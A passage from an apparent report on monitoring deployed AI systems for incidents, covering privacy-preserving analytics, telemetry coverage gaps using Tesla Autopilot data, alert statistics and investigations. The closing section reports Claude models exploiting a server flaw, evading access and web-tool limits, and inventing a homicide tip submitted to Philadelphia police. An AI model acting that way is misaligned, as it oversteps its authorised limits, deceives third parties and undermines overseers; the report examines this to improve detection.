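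These settings are extremely loose. When ε is 25, the definition allows a result to be about 72 billion times as likely with a given conversation as without it, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, even though the noise hindered this attacker. Stricter settings need more noise, and URANIA already misses some topics at loose ones. Its guarantee also covers single conversations, not people, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses an illness in 20 conversations, or for a bystander whom many users discuss, than for someone who mentions an illness once.

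### Secure hardware

Differential privacy controls what results reveal, but the company's staff may still be able to read the conversations behind them. Secure hardware addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the people who run the server can't read it. The processor can also issue a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. A user's device or an outside auditor can check that statement before any data is sent. If the company swaps in a program that exports whole conversations, the statement changes.

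Somebody still has to read the approved program and confirm that it does what the company promises, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. The protection also does little if the provider keeps an ordinary log of the same conversation elsewhere. Secure hardware would not have stopped the attack on Clio, because the attacker only needed to send conversations and read the published results.

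| Method | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Effect on a harm to ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio's summaries and thresholds | Staff browsing through conversations | Planted conversations that influence a description | A threshold of 50 hides it |
| Differential privacy, as in URANIA | Learning about one conversation from the results | Theft or misuse of the original text | A noisy count may show it, if the category already exists |
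| Secure hardware | Operators or thieves reading data during processing | Results that reveal too much | Depends on what the approved program releases |

Differential privacy protects the results and secure hardware protects the conversations, so they work well together. Summaries like Clio's are easier to add to an existing service and give analysts more to read, but users have to take more on trust.

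### A harm that befell ten people

All of these methods are designed to hide what happened to a few people, so they can also hide an incident that affects only a few. Suppose a chatbot begins to misread one medicine's leaflet and tells ten users to take twice the safe dose. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 as an example of a minimum cluster size, and report that OpenAI publishes usage results only for groups of 100 users. With a threshold of 50, the ten conversations would disappear from the results. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, so the conversations might instead end up in a large, harmless-looking group of questions about medicines.

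Sampling widens the gap. If the company analyses 1% of its conversations, about 5,000 users would have to receive the wrong dose before the sample included 50 of them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones.

Lowering the threshold to five would help with the ten users, but it would also expose small groups in every ordinary study. Thresholds can leak information even when they work as intended. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. If "high" is the only other category, a reader can work out that one conversation belongs there, even though Anthropic has withheld that number.

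A noisy count would probably show that about ten people had received the wrong dose, because its typical error is only about one person at the stricter setting used above. But this would work only if someone had already created a category for that mistake. Engineers would also see only the count, not the conversations, so they could not tell that the leaflet was the cause.

### Separate access for investigators

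A company can deal with this conflict by giving staff different levels of access to the same data. Analysts who study general use see only aggregated results. A few investigators may open individual conversations, and the system logs each one they open. Anthropic already separates the two groups. When it runs Clio for safety, only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and designated members of its Trust and Safety team review suspicious conversations in a secure environment.

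A company then needs an alternative to deleting every small cluster. Clio can rate how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones in a test of 200 conversations. The company could send small clusters with high ratings to investigators and discard the rest. That would catch ten requests for help with a poisoning, but it would probably miss the ten wrong doses, because each looks like a normal answer about medicine. An investigation of the wrong doses would have to begin with a complaint from one user. An investigator could then search for conversations with a similar meaning and find the other nine, which analysts restricted to aggregated results could not do.

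Each search should have a case number, a stated reason and an expiry date. The investigator can work without the users' names until it is time to warn them. Investigators should not be able to edit the log of searches, and somebody outside their team should compare it with the list of open cases. A log alone would not have been enough to stop Tesla staff from sharing recordings, because they had a legitimate reason to open many of the ones they shared. The viewing software also has to make copying difficult and hide details the task does not require, such as location.

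This arrangement has drawbacks besides the salaries of the people who run it. If one alert in five points to a real harm, investigators will read four harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the users in those four will lose some privacy for no benefit. The company also has to keep identifiable text long enough to investigate, and someone could steal it. Approvals slow investigations down. The access log is sensitive because it shows whom the company has been investigating. The company can no longer promise users that nobody will ever read what they write, so it should state in its privacy notice when somebody might.

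Some conversations will remain inaccessible to the provider. Anthropic excludes organisations with zero data retention agreements from Clio, even for safety work. If such an organisation deploys a medical chatbot, it will have to keep the conversations and appoint investigators itself.

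## Finding out what the data miss

Conversations that a provider cannot open are one of several gaps in what it knows about its system. A low incident count may mean that the system rarely fails, or that the telemetry rarely records its failures. To tell which, analysts need to know coverage, the share of all use or of all failures that the telemetry captures. They also need to know exposure, the amount of use (miles, conversations, tasks) they divide failures by to get a rate. Tesla's crash statistics for Autopilot had problems with both, and the problems are unusually well documented because a regulator had other evidence to compare the statistics with.

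### 956 crashes

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and Tesla issued a recall in December 2023. NHTSA published its findings the following April in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

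Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. They studied camera footage, logs and event recorder data for the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

| What the investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
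| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| The driver probably switched off the steering by accident | 111 | None listed |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The evidence was too thin to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
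| Other | 37 | None listed |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those 109 the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where they could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

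NHTSA's review also found that Tesla was unaware of some crashes with Autopilot on, including severe ones, because its telemetry had missed them. A car could report a crash automatically only if it had a mobile signal and the impact had not damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly received data only when the crash set off a pyrotechnic device, a small charge that inflates an airbag, tightens a seat belt or lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, airbags went off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes.

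These losses are not random. A car that passes through an area without a signal can in principle report its miles later, but a car with a broken antenna may never report its crash. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because of the damage. He points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the system therefore undercounts the worst crashes. Tesla concedes in its safety report that poor connectivity and damaged equipment may affect which events it captures, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

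NHTSA concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot on was uncertain. It based its defect finding on how the crashes had happened rather than a simple comparison of totals.

### Miles per recorded crash

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a US average of one for every 702,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). The two figures cover different kinds of crash, so the ninefold gap between them doesn't show that Autopilot is nine times as safe as ordinary driving.

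A car that crashes exactly as often and as badly as the average car will appear about 5.6 times as safe (1 ÷ 0.18) if its maker counts only the crashes that fire an airbag and compares them with every crash in police records. Tesla's comparison was less lopsided. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's advantage shrank from tenfold to about threefold.

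Benedetti did not think the system was really three times as safe, because exposure differs too. The average Tesla is about 4 years old and the average US vehicle nearly 13, and newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on fast roads, where crashes are rarer. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much the roads mattered. In Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with only features such as automatic emergency braking. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of the other miles. A national study had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it. The roads alone would therefore give Autopilot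 a crash rate of

(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) ≈ 0.63

times the other cars' rate, which is most of the 43% gap. Goodall's full calculation left Autopilot 10% ahead. The road shares came from only 25 Teslas, so the 10% is rough, but nobody should quote the 43% without the adjustment.

### Tesla's method and its defence

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it has published its method. It counts a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deploys while Autopilot is on or within five seconds after it switches off. Tesla has called this conservative and said it includes nearly every crash above about 12 miles per hour. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which includes more crashes where the driver took over after the system had already made a mistake.

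In November 2025 Tesla began publishing figures for Full Self-Driving that exclude Autopilot. Tesla argues that the best comparison is between its own cars with the system on and off, because both groups report through the same telemetry. It adds that national data are incomplete, because about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to police. The missing crashes make ordinary drivers look safer than they are, which puts Tesla at a disadvantage in comparisons with national data, though crashes that need a tow truck are probably reported more often than most.

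Comparing cars within one fleet is a good way to address the coverage problem. A violent crash can break an antenna whether a person or the software was steering, so the missing crashes should partly cancel out. The software's safety advantage also shrinks in this comparison. Koopman calculated that, based on Tesla's figures, Full Self-Driving was 5.9 times as safe as the US average but only 1.8 times as safe as a Tesla with modern safety features and a human driver.

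Exposure is still a problem within the fleet. Tesla's *Article 39*, prepared as evidence for European regulators, compares driving on similar types of road and reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. But Tesla cannot yet sort the fleet's miles by traffic, weather or time of day, and warns that the results are associations, not proof of cause. If drivers switch the system off in fog, the foggy miles count as manual driving. Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver to take over, compares them with human-driven cars in the same cities, adjusts for road type, and compares airbag crashes only with airbag crashes.

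### Gaps in an AI provider's data

Zero data retention creates the most obvious gap for AI, and the size of that gap can change with contract terms. In June 2026, Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even when customers used them through another company's cloud. Business customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported the reversal. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use its Fable 5 models without retention for their own internal applications. It describes this as a temporary step towards letting monitoring data stay in customer-controlled cloud storage. An incident rate for one of these models may therefore cover different customers in July and in October.

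PitchBook (2026), an investment analysis company, estimated that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which gives some idea of how much a study of consumer chats can leave out. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, excluded all business customers from their published findings on how people use Claude. The share of conversations hidden by zero data retention could be much smaller than 80%, because that figure measures revenue and only some of those businesses have zero data retention. A provider can calculate the hidden share from its bills, because it charges most business customers by the amount of text they process.

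A second gap in the data comes from models that other cloud companies resell, and its size depends on the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers some models only to customers who let it keep their data and share it with the model's developer. For other models, the developer may depend on the cloud company for even a count of requests. Downloaded models are harder still to track. A developer can count downloads, but these are a poor measure of exposure because one copy may serve a whole hospital group while another sits unused on a laptop.

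A provider that stored every conversation would still miss harm that happens afterward. The share of outcomes it misses can be close to 100% for a medical chatbot, even when it can read every chat. The deployer may know what happened to the patient, but as Rao and colleagues note, privacy promises to business customers can prevent the deployer from passing on the logs. One way to measure the share missed is to contact a random sample of users a few weeks later and compare their answers with what the monitor recorded.

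When users leave without complaining, the provider can see that their accounts are inactive but not why. Similarly, makers of less connected cars hear about a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A survey of current users will miss the people who left, so the provider has to survey a sample of them, and many will not reply. Participants in NIST's workshops pointed out that employers' monitoring can miss conversations too, because staff who have an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for some questions.

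Gaps can also exist inside a developer. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents did not cover reinforcement-learning training runs when METR's tests began.

### What the unseen 40% can hide

Suppose a provider can see 60% of its traffic and finds 2 incidents per 100,000 conversations there. If the rate in the other 40% is *u*, the overall rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × *u*. With ten million conversations a month, the provider knows of 120 incidents in the six million it can see.

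| Rate in the unseen traffic | Overall rate per 100,000 | Incidents a month | Share the provider knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high (1) | 1.6 | 160 | 75% |
| The same (2) | 2.0 | 200 | 60% |
| Five times as high (10) | 5.2 | 520 | 23% |
| Ten times as high (20) | 9.2 | 920 | 13% |

Data that cover 60% of the use can thus cover 23% of the incidents. The overall rate must be at least 1.2, which assumes no incidents in the unseen traffic, but the data set no useful upper limit. It is also unclear whether the unseen traffic has a higher or lower incident rate. Hospitals and banks may want zero retention because their work is sensitive, but they may also test their systems more carefully than a hobbyist does.

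A modest sample could show whether the unseen traffic is much worse. The provider could ask some zero-retention customers to run the same check on their own servers and send back only the counts. In 200,000 conversations, a rate of 2 incidents per 100,000 would produce about 4 incidents, and a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about 20. If incidents are independent and the provider treats a count of 10 or more as evidence of the higher rate, it has less than a 1% chance of mistaking one rate for the other. But the customers who agree to help may be more careful than the rest, so the provider should choose whom to ask at random and report how many refused.

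### When the number of reports rises

Tesla accounted for 1,043 driver-assistance crash reports to NHTSA in 2025 and 826 in the first six months of 2026, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (2026). It has filed about 85% of all such reports. The totals do not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, partly because companies differ in how many of their crashes they detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers with good telemetry may report more crashes because they know about more of them. Tesla makes the same argument in an answer that a member quoted in a forum thread started by REM, a Tesla owner. The totals also depend on how much people use the system, and miles on Full Self-Driving in cars with Tesla's newer computer rose about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025. NHTSA does not require makers to report mileage,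 so outsiders cannot turn the totals into crash rates.

The same thing can happen when an AI company improves its monitoring. If 300 incidents occur every month and a better classifier raises the share detected from 40% to 60%, the count goes from 120 to 180 with no extra harm. Easier reporting also raises the count, as Microsoft found when Windows Vista let people agree once to all future crash reports. A manager who treats every rise in the count as bad news will discourage these improvements.

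To find out what caused a rise in incidents, the company can run the old classifier alongside the new one for a few weeks. If the old one's count stays flat, the extra incidents probably come from better detection. The company can also check how severe the incidents are. People tend to report serious harm even when reporting is difficult, so an increase confined to minor complaints suggests that reporting has become easier, while an increase in injuries is harder to explain that way.

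A fall in reports can be just as misleading. In October 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about an audit it had opened after finding that many of the company's reports described crashes from several months earlier or more (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Such delays make the latest months look safer than they were, so a company should mark recent figures as incomplete until most late reports have arrived.

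### When the model changes

Changes in definition can make new data impossible to compare with old data. Tesla renamed its driving categories in 2021, and Goodall could no longer compare the new crash rates with the old ones. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, as Consumer Reports noted.

New software can make figures from before and after its release hard to compare, even if every definition stays the same, because people use a better system for harder tasks. The highway share of Full Self-Driving miles fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, which Tesla attributes to version 13 of the software. Similarly, when a coding model improves, developers may give it whole projects instead of single functions. The model can then cause more incidents per task even though it is better at every kind of task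 it used to do.

A new AI model may also disrupt the monitor. Engineers have to retrain an activation probe for each new model, because the internal numbers no longer mean the same thing. If the old probe found 2 incidents per 100,000 in last month's traffic and the new one finds 3 after the launch, the company cannot tell whether the model or the probe caused the increase.

The best remedy is to run both models for a few weeks, assigning a random share of conversations to the old one so that both receive similar work. People also review random samples from each, using the same written definition of an incident, to learn how much each probe misses. If the company has already retired the old model, it should start a new series and mark the break on the chart, because joining the two lines would suggest a comparison that it hasn't made.

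### Checking the coverage

A company can test its monitor by planting failures of known number and type. Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test on Clio, using artificial chats with known topics, but they ran it away from live traffic. Sending the planted failures through the live service also tests the connections between that service and the monitor. Staff can use test accounts to send them through every app and cloud that carries the model, then count how many reach an investigator. If none arrive from one cloud, the problem is probably a broken connection rather than a weak classifier.

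If the monitor catches 70 of 100 planted failures, its true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. In the earlier example, the 120 known incidents would imply about 171 in the visible traffic. That estimate is probably too low, because staff can only plant failures they have thought of. They also have to label the planted cases so they can remove them from the real count.

Planted cases won't reveal when monitoring fails together with the system being monitored, as Tesla's antennas did. An outage that stops an agent halfway through a task may also stop its log, and an agent with broad permissions could delete the log by accident. Each deployment should send a failure count every hour, even when the count is zero, so that if the messages stop, engineers know they have lost data and don't assume there were no failures.

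Complaints and outside records can reveal incidents that telemetry missed, which is how NHTSA found the unreported Autopilot crashes. For AI, useful records include refunds, support tickets, hospital incident files, insurance claims and lawsuits. News reports help less. A participant in a NIST workshop warned that incident monitoring already depends too much on what journalists cover.

Two lists of incidents can also give an estimate of the total. Say the monitor found 120 incidents in a month, outside sources confirmed 50, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the 50 from outside sources, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.4, or 300. That is close to the 286 that the planted failures imply if the unseen traffic resembles the rest. If only 10 incidents were on both lists, the estimate would be 600. That would mean either that the unseen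 traffic is much worse than the rest or that the planted failures were too easy to catch.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch an incident whether or not it led to a complaint. Serious incidents are usually more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

A provider should publish its coverage alongside any incident rate. The statement needs to include:

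- The share of use that it can count, check automatically and keep for investigation, with separate figures for its own apps, business customers and each cloud.
- The share of planted failures that it catches, by type.
- Which outcomes it follows up after the conversation, and for how many users.
- Any change of model, classifier, definition or contract since the previous figure.

If the developer also releases models for download, it should list their use as unknown. Otherwise "100% of traffic" may mean only the traffic on its own servers. Companies may object that such detail would show attackers where monitoring is weakest and give competitors information about their customers. They could publish rounded totals and give the breakdown to an auditor in confidence. Even rounded totals would show that the provider in the example checks 60% of conversations and catches about 70% of the planted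 failures in them. If the rest of its traffic is similar, it learns of roughly 42% of its incidents.

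## Detecting and investigating an incident

An incident that shows up in the telemetry does no good there until somebody recognises it and acts. Take the earlier example of the chatbot that misread a medicine's leaflet and gave ten users the wrong dose. The work then runs roughly in this order:

1. A signal arrives. One user complains, or a classifier gives an answer a high risk score.
2. The signal passes a threshold, and software turns it into an alert that a person will see.
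3. That person triages the alert, which means deciding whether the problem is real and how soon somebody must deal with it.
4. An investigator reconstructs the event from its trace and searches for similar conversations.
5. Engineers look for the cause, in this case the misread leaflet.
6. The team judges the severity from how many people followed the advice and how badly it could have hurt them.
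7. Somebody with the authority to do so decides what happens next, such as blocking questions about that medicine or warning the ten users.

These steps can happen in a different order. Tesla began restoring its old steering settings while its engineers were still looking for the cause, which was sensible because a rollback was easy and a loss of power steering was dangerous. But someone needs the authority to make that decision. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly.

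*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A company that builds only automated monitoring can therefore expect to miss many incidents or learn of them late.

### Why a model has no red line

The maker of a jet engine knows how hot the exhaust gas may get and how much the shaft may vibrate, because its engineers designed and tested the engine to run within those limits. A reading outside them is abnormal whichever airline owns the plane. Normal readings vary with altitude and throttle, but software can correct for this.

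A general-purpose model has no normal range for its answers. A table of lethal drug doses is routine in a toxicologist's software and alarming in an app for teenagers. A sudden rise in essays about *Macbeth* may only mean that students have exams soon.

Some parts of the service have normal ranges. Response times and failed tool calls behave much like engine readings, and answers to questions in English should rarely contain Chinese characters. A narrow product can also have a normal range. If a bank's customer assistant starts writing poetry, something has probably gone wrong, but the provider wouldn't find a poem unusual. Deployers can therefore detect some failures that providers can't, even when both see the same text.

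### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a rule written in advance, such as "alert if an agent tries to delete files outside its project". Tesla's steering alert was one such rule. Rules work immediately, and an investigator can see exactly why one fired. They suit actions better than answers, because a deletion or a payment has a definite form in the log, unlike bad medical advice.

Rules check one step at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload the file, when its permissions allow each step. Pan and colleagues recommend pairing rules for clearly prohibited actions with a monitor that reads the whole sequence and compares it with the authorised task. Neither the rules nor the monitor helps much with kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated.

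### Tests for change over time

Some faults show up only as a small, lasting rise in an ordinary number. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. For each day *t*, the analyst calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's count, *μ* is the normal average, and *k* is an allowance for chance, usually half the rise the analyst wants to detect. The total, *S*ₜ, starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of good days doesn't hide a later problem. An alert goes out when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit, *h*.

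Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random conversations a day and normally find 20 wrong answers. The team wants to know if the average rises to 25, so it sets *k* at 2.5 and *h* at 20. After a faulty release, a week might look like this:

| Day | Wrong answers | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 26 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 26 | 20.5 |

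No single day looks alarming, but the total passes 20 on the seventh day. With these settings, the test takes about eight days on average to detect a rise to 25 and raises a false alarm less than once a year. A rule that triggers only when a single day has 34 or more wrong answers raises a false alarm about once a year and takes about 20 days to detect the same rise.

Halving *h* to 10 cuts the wait to four or five days but causes a false alarm roughly every two months. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from late detection. They also warn that records in a stream often depend on one another, which breaks the assumptions behind simple tests. For example, weekend users may ask different questions from weekday users, so the team may need a separate *μ* for each. The team also needs a new *μ* when it changes the reviewers or the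 definition of a wrong answer.

CUSUM can only watch a number that somebody has chosen to count, and it is useless for a single disastrous event.

### Clustering for problems nobody listed

Clustering conversations by meaning, as Clio does, doesn't require a list of problems in advance. Anthropic found the spam network this way. An analyst can run the clustering every week and look at clusters that are new or have grown quickly. If a cluster contains a harm, the team can write a rule or train a classifier for it and count cases from then on.

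The method produces many false leads. If an analyst compares 1,000 clusters with the previous week and flags any change that chance would produce only 1% of the time, they will flag about ten clusters in a week when nothing has happened. A threshold of one in 100,000 would reduce that to about one false lead in two years, but it would also miss modest changes. Somebody also has to read a few conversations to learn whether an unfamiliar cluster is harmful.

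### How many alerts are real

Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on both how common the problem is and how good the classifier is, so it can be very low for rare harms.

If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, 10 million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,000 produces 950 true alerts and 49,995 false ones. Its precision is 950 ÷ 50,945, or 1.9%.

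In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate,

precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same classifier gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Harmful conversations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

Developers often test classifiers on sets in which about half the examples are harmful, so a product advertised with 99.5% precision may give 53 false alerts for every true one in use. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic rather than the precision.

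One reviewer spending two minutes on each of the 50,945 alerts would need about 42 working weeks. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will get harder as systems grow. Tired reviewers start dismissing alerts without reading them.

A second check helps a lot. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a precision of 63%, and a reviewer can read them all in about 45 hours. But the second check also misses 95 harms, in addition to the 50 that the first classifier missed.

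This result holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both misclassify crime fiction, the second will approve many of the first one's errors. If it keeps 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 10,000 false alerts remain and precision falls to 8%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to have this problem, so the team should measure the second check on alerts from the first, not on a fresh test set.

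### Why the alert count is a poor estimate of harm

A manager who sees 50,945 alerts may want to know how many harms there were. The obvious method is to subtract the expected false alarms and correct for the missed cases:

estimated harms = (alerts − *f* × conversations) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With the right value of *f*, this gives (50,945 − 50,000) ÷ 0.945, or 1,000. But if the team believes the false-alarm rate is 0.49% instead of 0.5%, it subtracts 49,000 and gets 2,058, so an error of one hundredth of a percentage point roughly doubles the estimate. If the team believes the rate is 0.51%, the estimate is negative.

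Few teams know a false-alarm rate precisely, because they would have to label about 500,000 harmless conversations to bring its standard error down to 0.01 percentage points.

Reading a random sample of the alerts takes far less work. In a sample of 5,000, reviewers should find about 93 true alerts, give or take 10. Scaling up to all the alerts gives about 950 true ones, with an error of around 10%. Dividing that by 0.95, the share of harms the monitor flags, gives the number of harms. The 95% is an estimate, which the team has to check with planted failures or a random sample of unflagged conversations.

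### From an alert to a decision

Once triage confirms a problem, the investigator needs the trace and a record of what the company changed recently. Sidhu and colleagues also include organisational records, such as who approved a change and which risks they accepted. A log of the model's actions can show that an agent had permission to delete files, but not why someone gave it that permission.

Pan and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into four levels: a technical component, such as the model or a database; the agent's operating loop, including its checks and stopping rules; the agent's conduct, such as acting without authorisation; and the network of agents or people around it. One incident can involve several levels, so an investigator who stops at the first plausible cause may blame the model for something that an approval step would have prevented.

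Pan and colleagues start by measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that most failures of AI agents are minor and a few are catastrophic, which makes the average hard to estimate from experience. Suppose one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and that 99% of those failures cost $10 and 1% cost $100,000. The true risk is about $1 a task. A team that has seen 50 failures has a 60% chance of having seen none of the $100,000 failures, in which case it would estimate the risk at one cent a task.

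Severity should therefore reflect what could easily have happened as well as what did. Other high-risk industries formally collect reports of near misses for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI and no agreed severity scale. They also found no agreement on whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many. The ten wrong doses could be counted either way, so a company should choose a rule and publish it with its incident counts.

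The response can increase with the severity of the incident. Pan and colleagues suggest starting with extra logging, then pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and finally isolating the whole system. The early steps cause little enough disruption that a weak alert can justify them.

### Degraded answers in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. According to the status notice reproduced in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more widespread on 29 August. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September.

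The 5 August bug sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to snowan's notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, and 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

In a passage quoted in Willison's post *Anthropic*, Anthropic explains that its evaluations did not capture the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that makes an error and then corrects it still passes the test, but its user has waited longer and read incorrect output.

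Users did notice, but their reports were hard to use. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent infrastructure changes, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's account. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. A triage team shouldn't dismiss a complaint because the user is wrong about the cause, since the problem may still be real.

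Privacy controls slowed the search further by limiting how and when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The case is good evidence that privacy protection slows detection, though the company did not estimate how many days the controls added.

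Some of that difficulty was probably avoidable, because a team can identify which server handled a conversation without reading it. Suppose 5% of responses normally fail a quality check, but 10% fail when they come from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would rise only from 5% to 5.04%, and the team would need about 1.2 million scored responses to distinguish that rise from chance. If it compared types of server separately, a few hundred responses from the affected servers would be enough. Splitting every quality measure by hardware, region and software version takes little work and doesn't reveal the text of any conversation.

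Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and closed the incident on 17 September. A similar problem followed within months. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026, each affecting a different share of users on a different schedule. Again, the symptoms varied too much to suggest a common explanation. Overlapping changes seem to be a recurring problem for AI companies, which release changes often.

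### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's other case, described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), comes from the company's own tests and internal work, so it gives no failure rate for deployed products. It is still useful here because the models acted on real websites and the company found out afterwards.

The report describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

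On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

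Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable.

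None of the usual human signals was available, because the test had no user to complain and the spam filter hid the tip from the people it might have misled. Statistical tests and clustering would have missed it too, because there was only one form. A fixed rule against any test submitting a form to an outside website without approval could have worked. A rule covering only ".gov" addresses would have failed, because the police site was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

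The incident involved all four of Pan and colleagues' levels. The model invented a sighting, no check stopped it before it pressed the button, the message was dishonest, and the test's designers had connected the model to live websites and given it incomplete instructions. Retraining the model would address only some of these problems.

### How the search found it late

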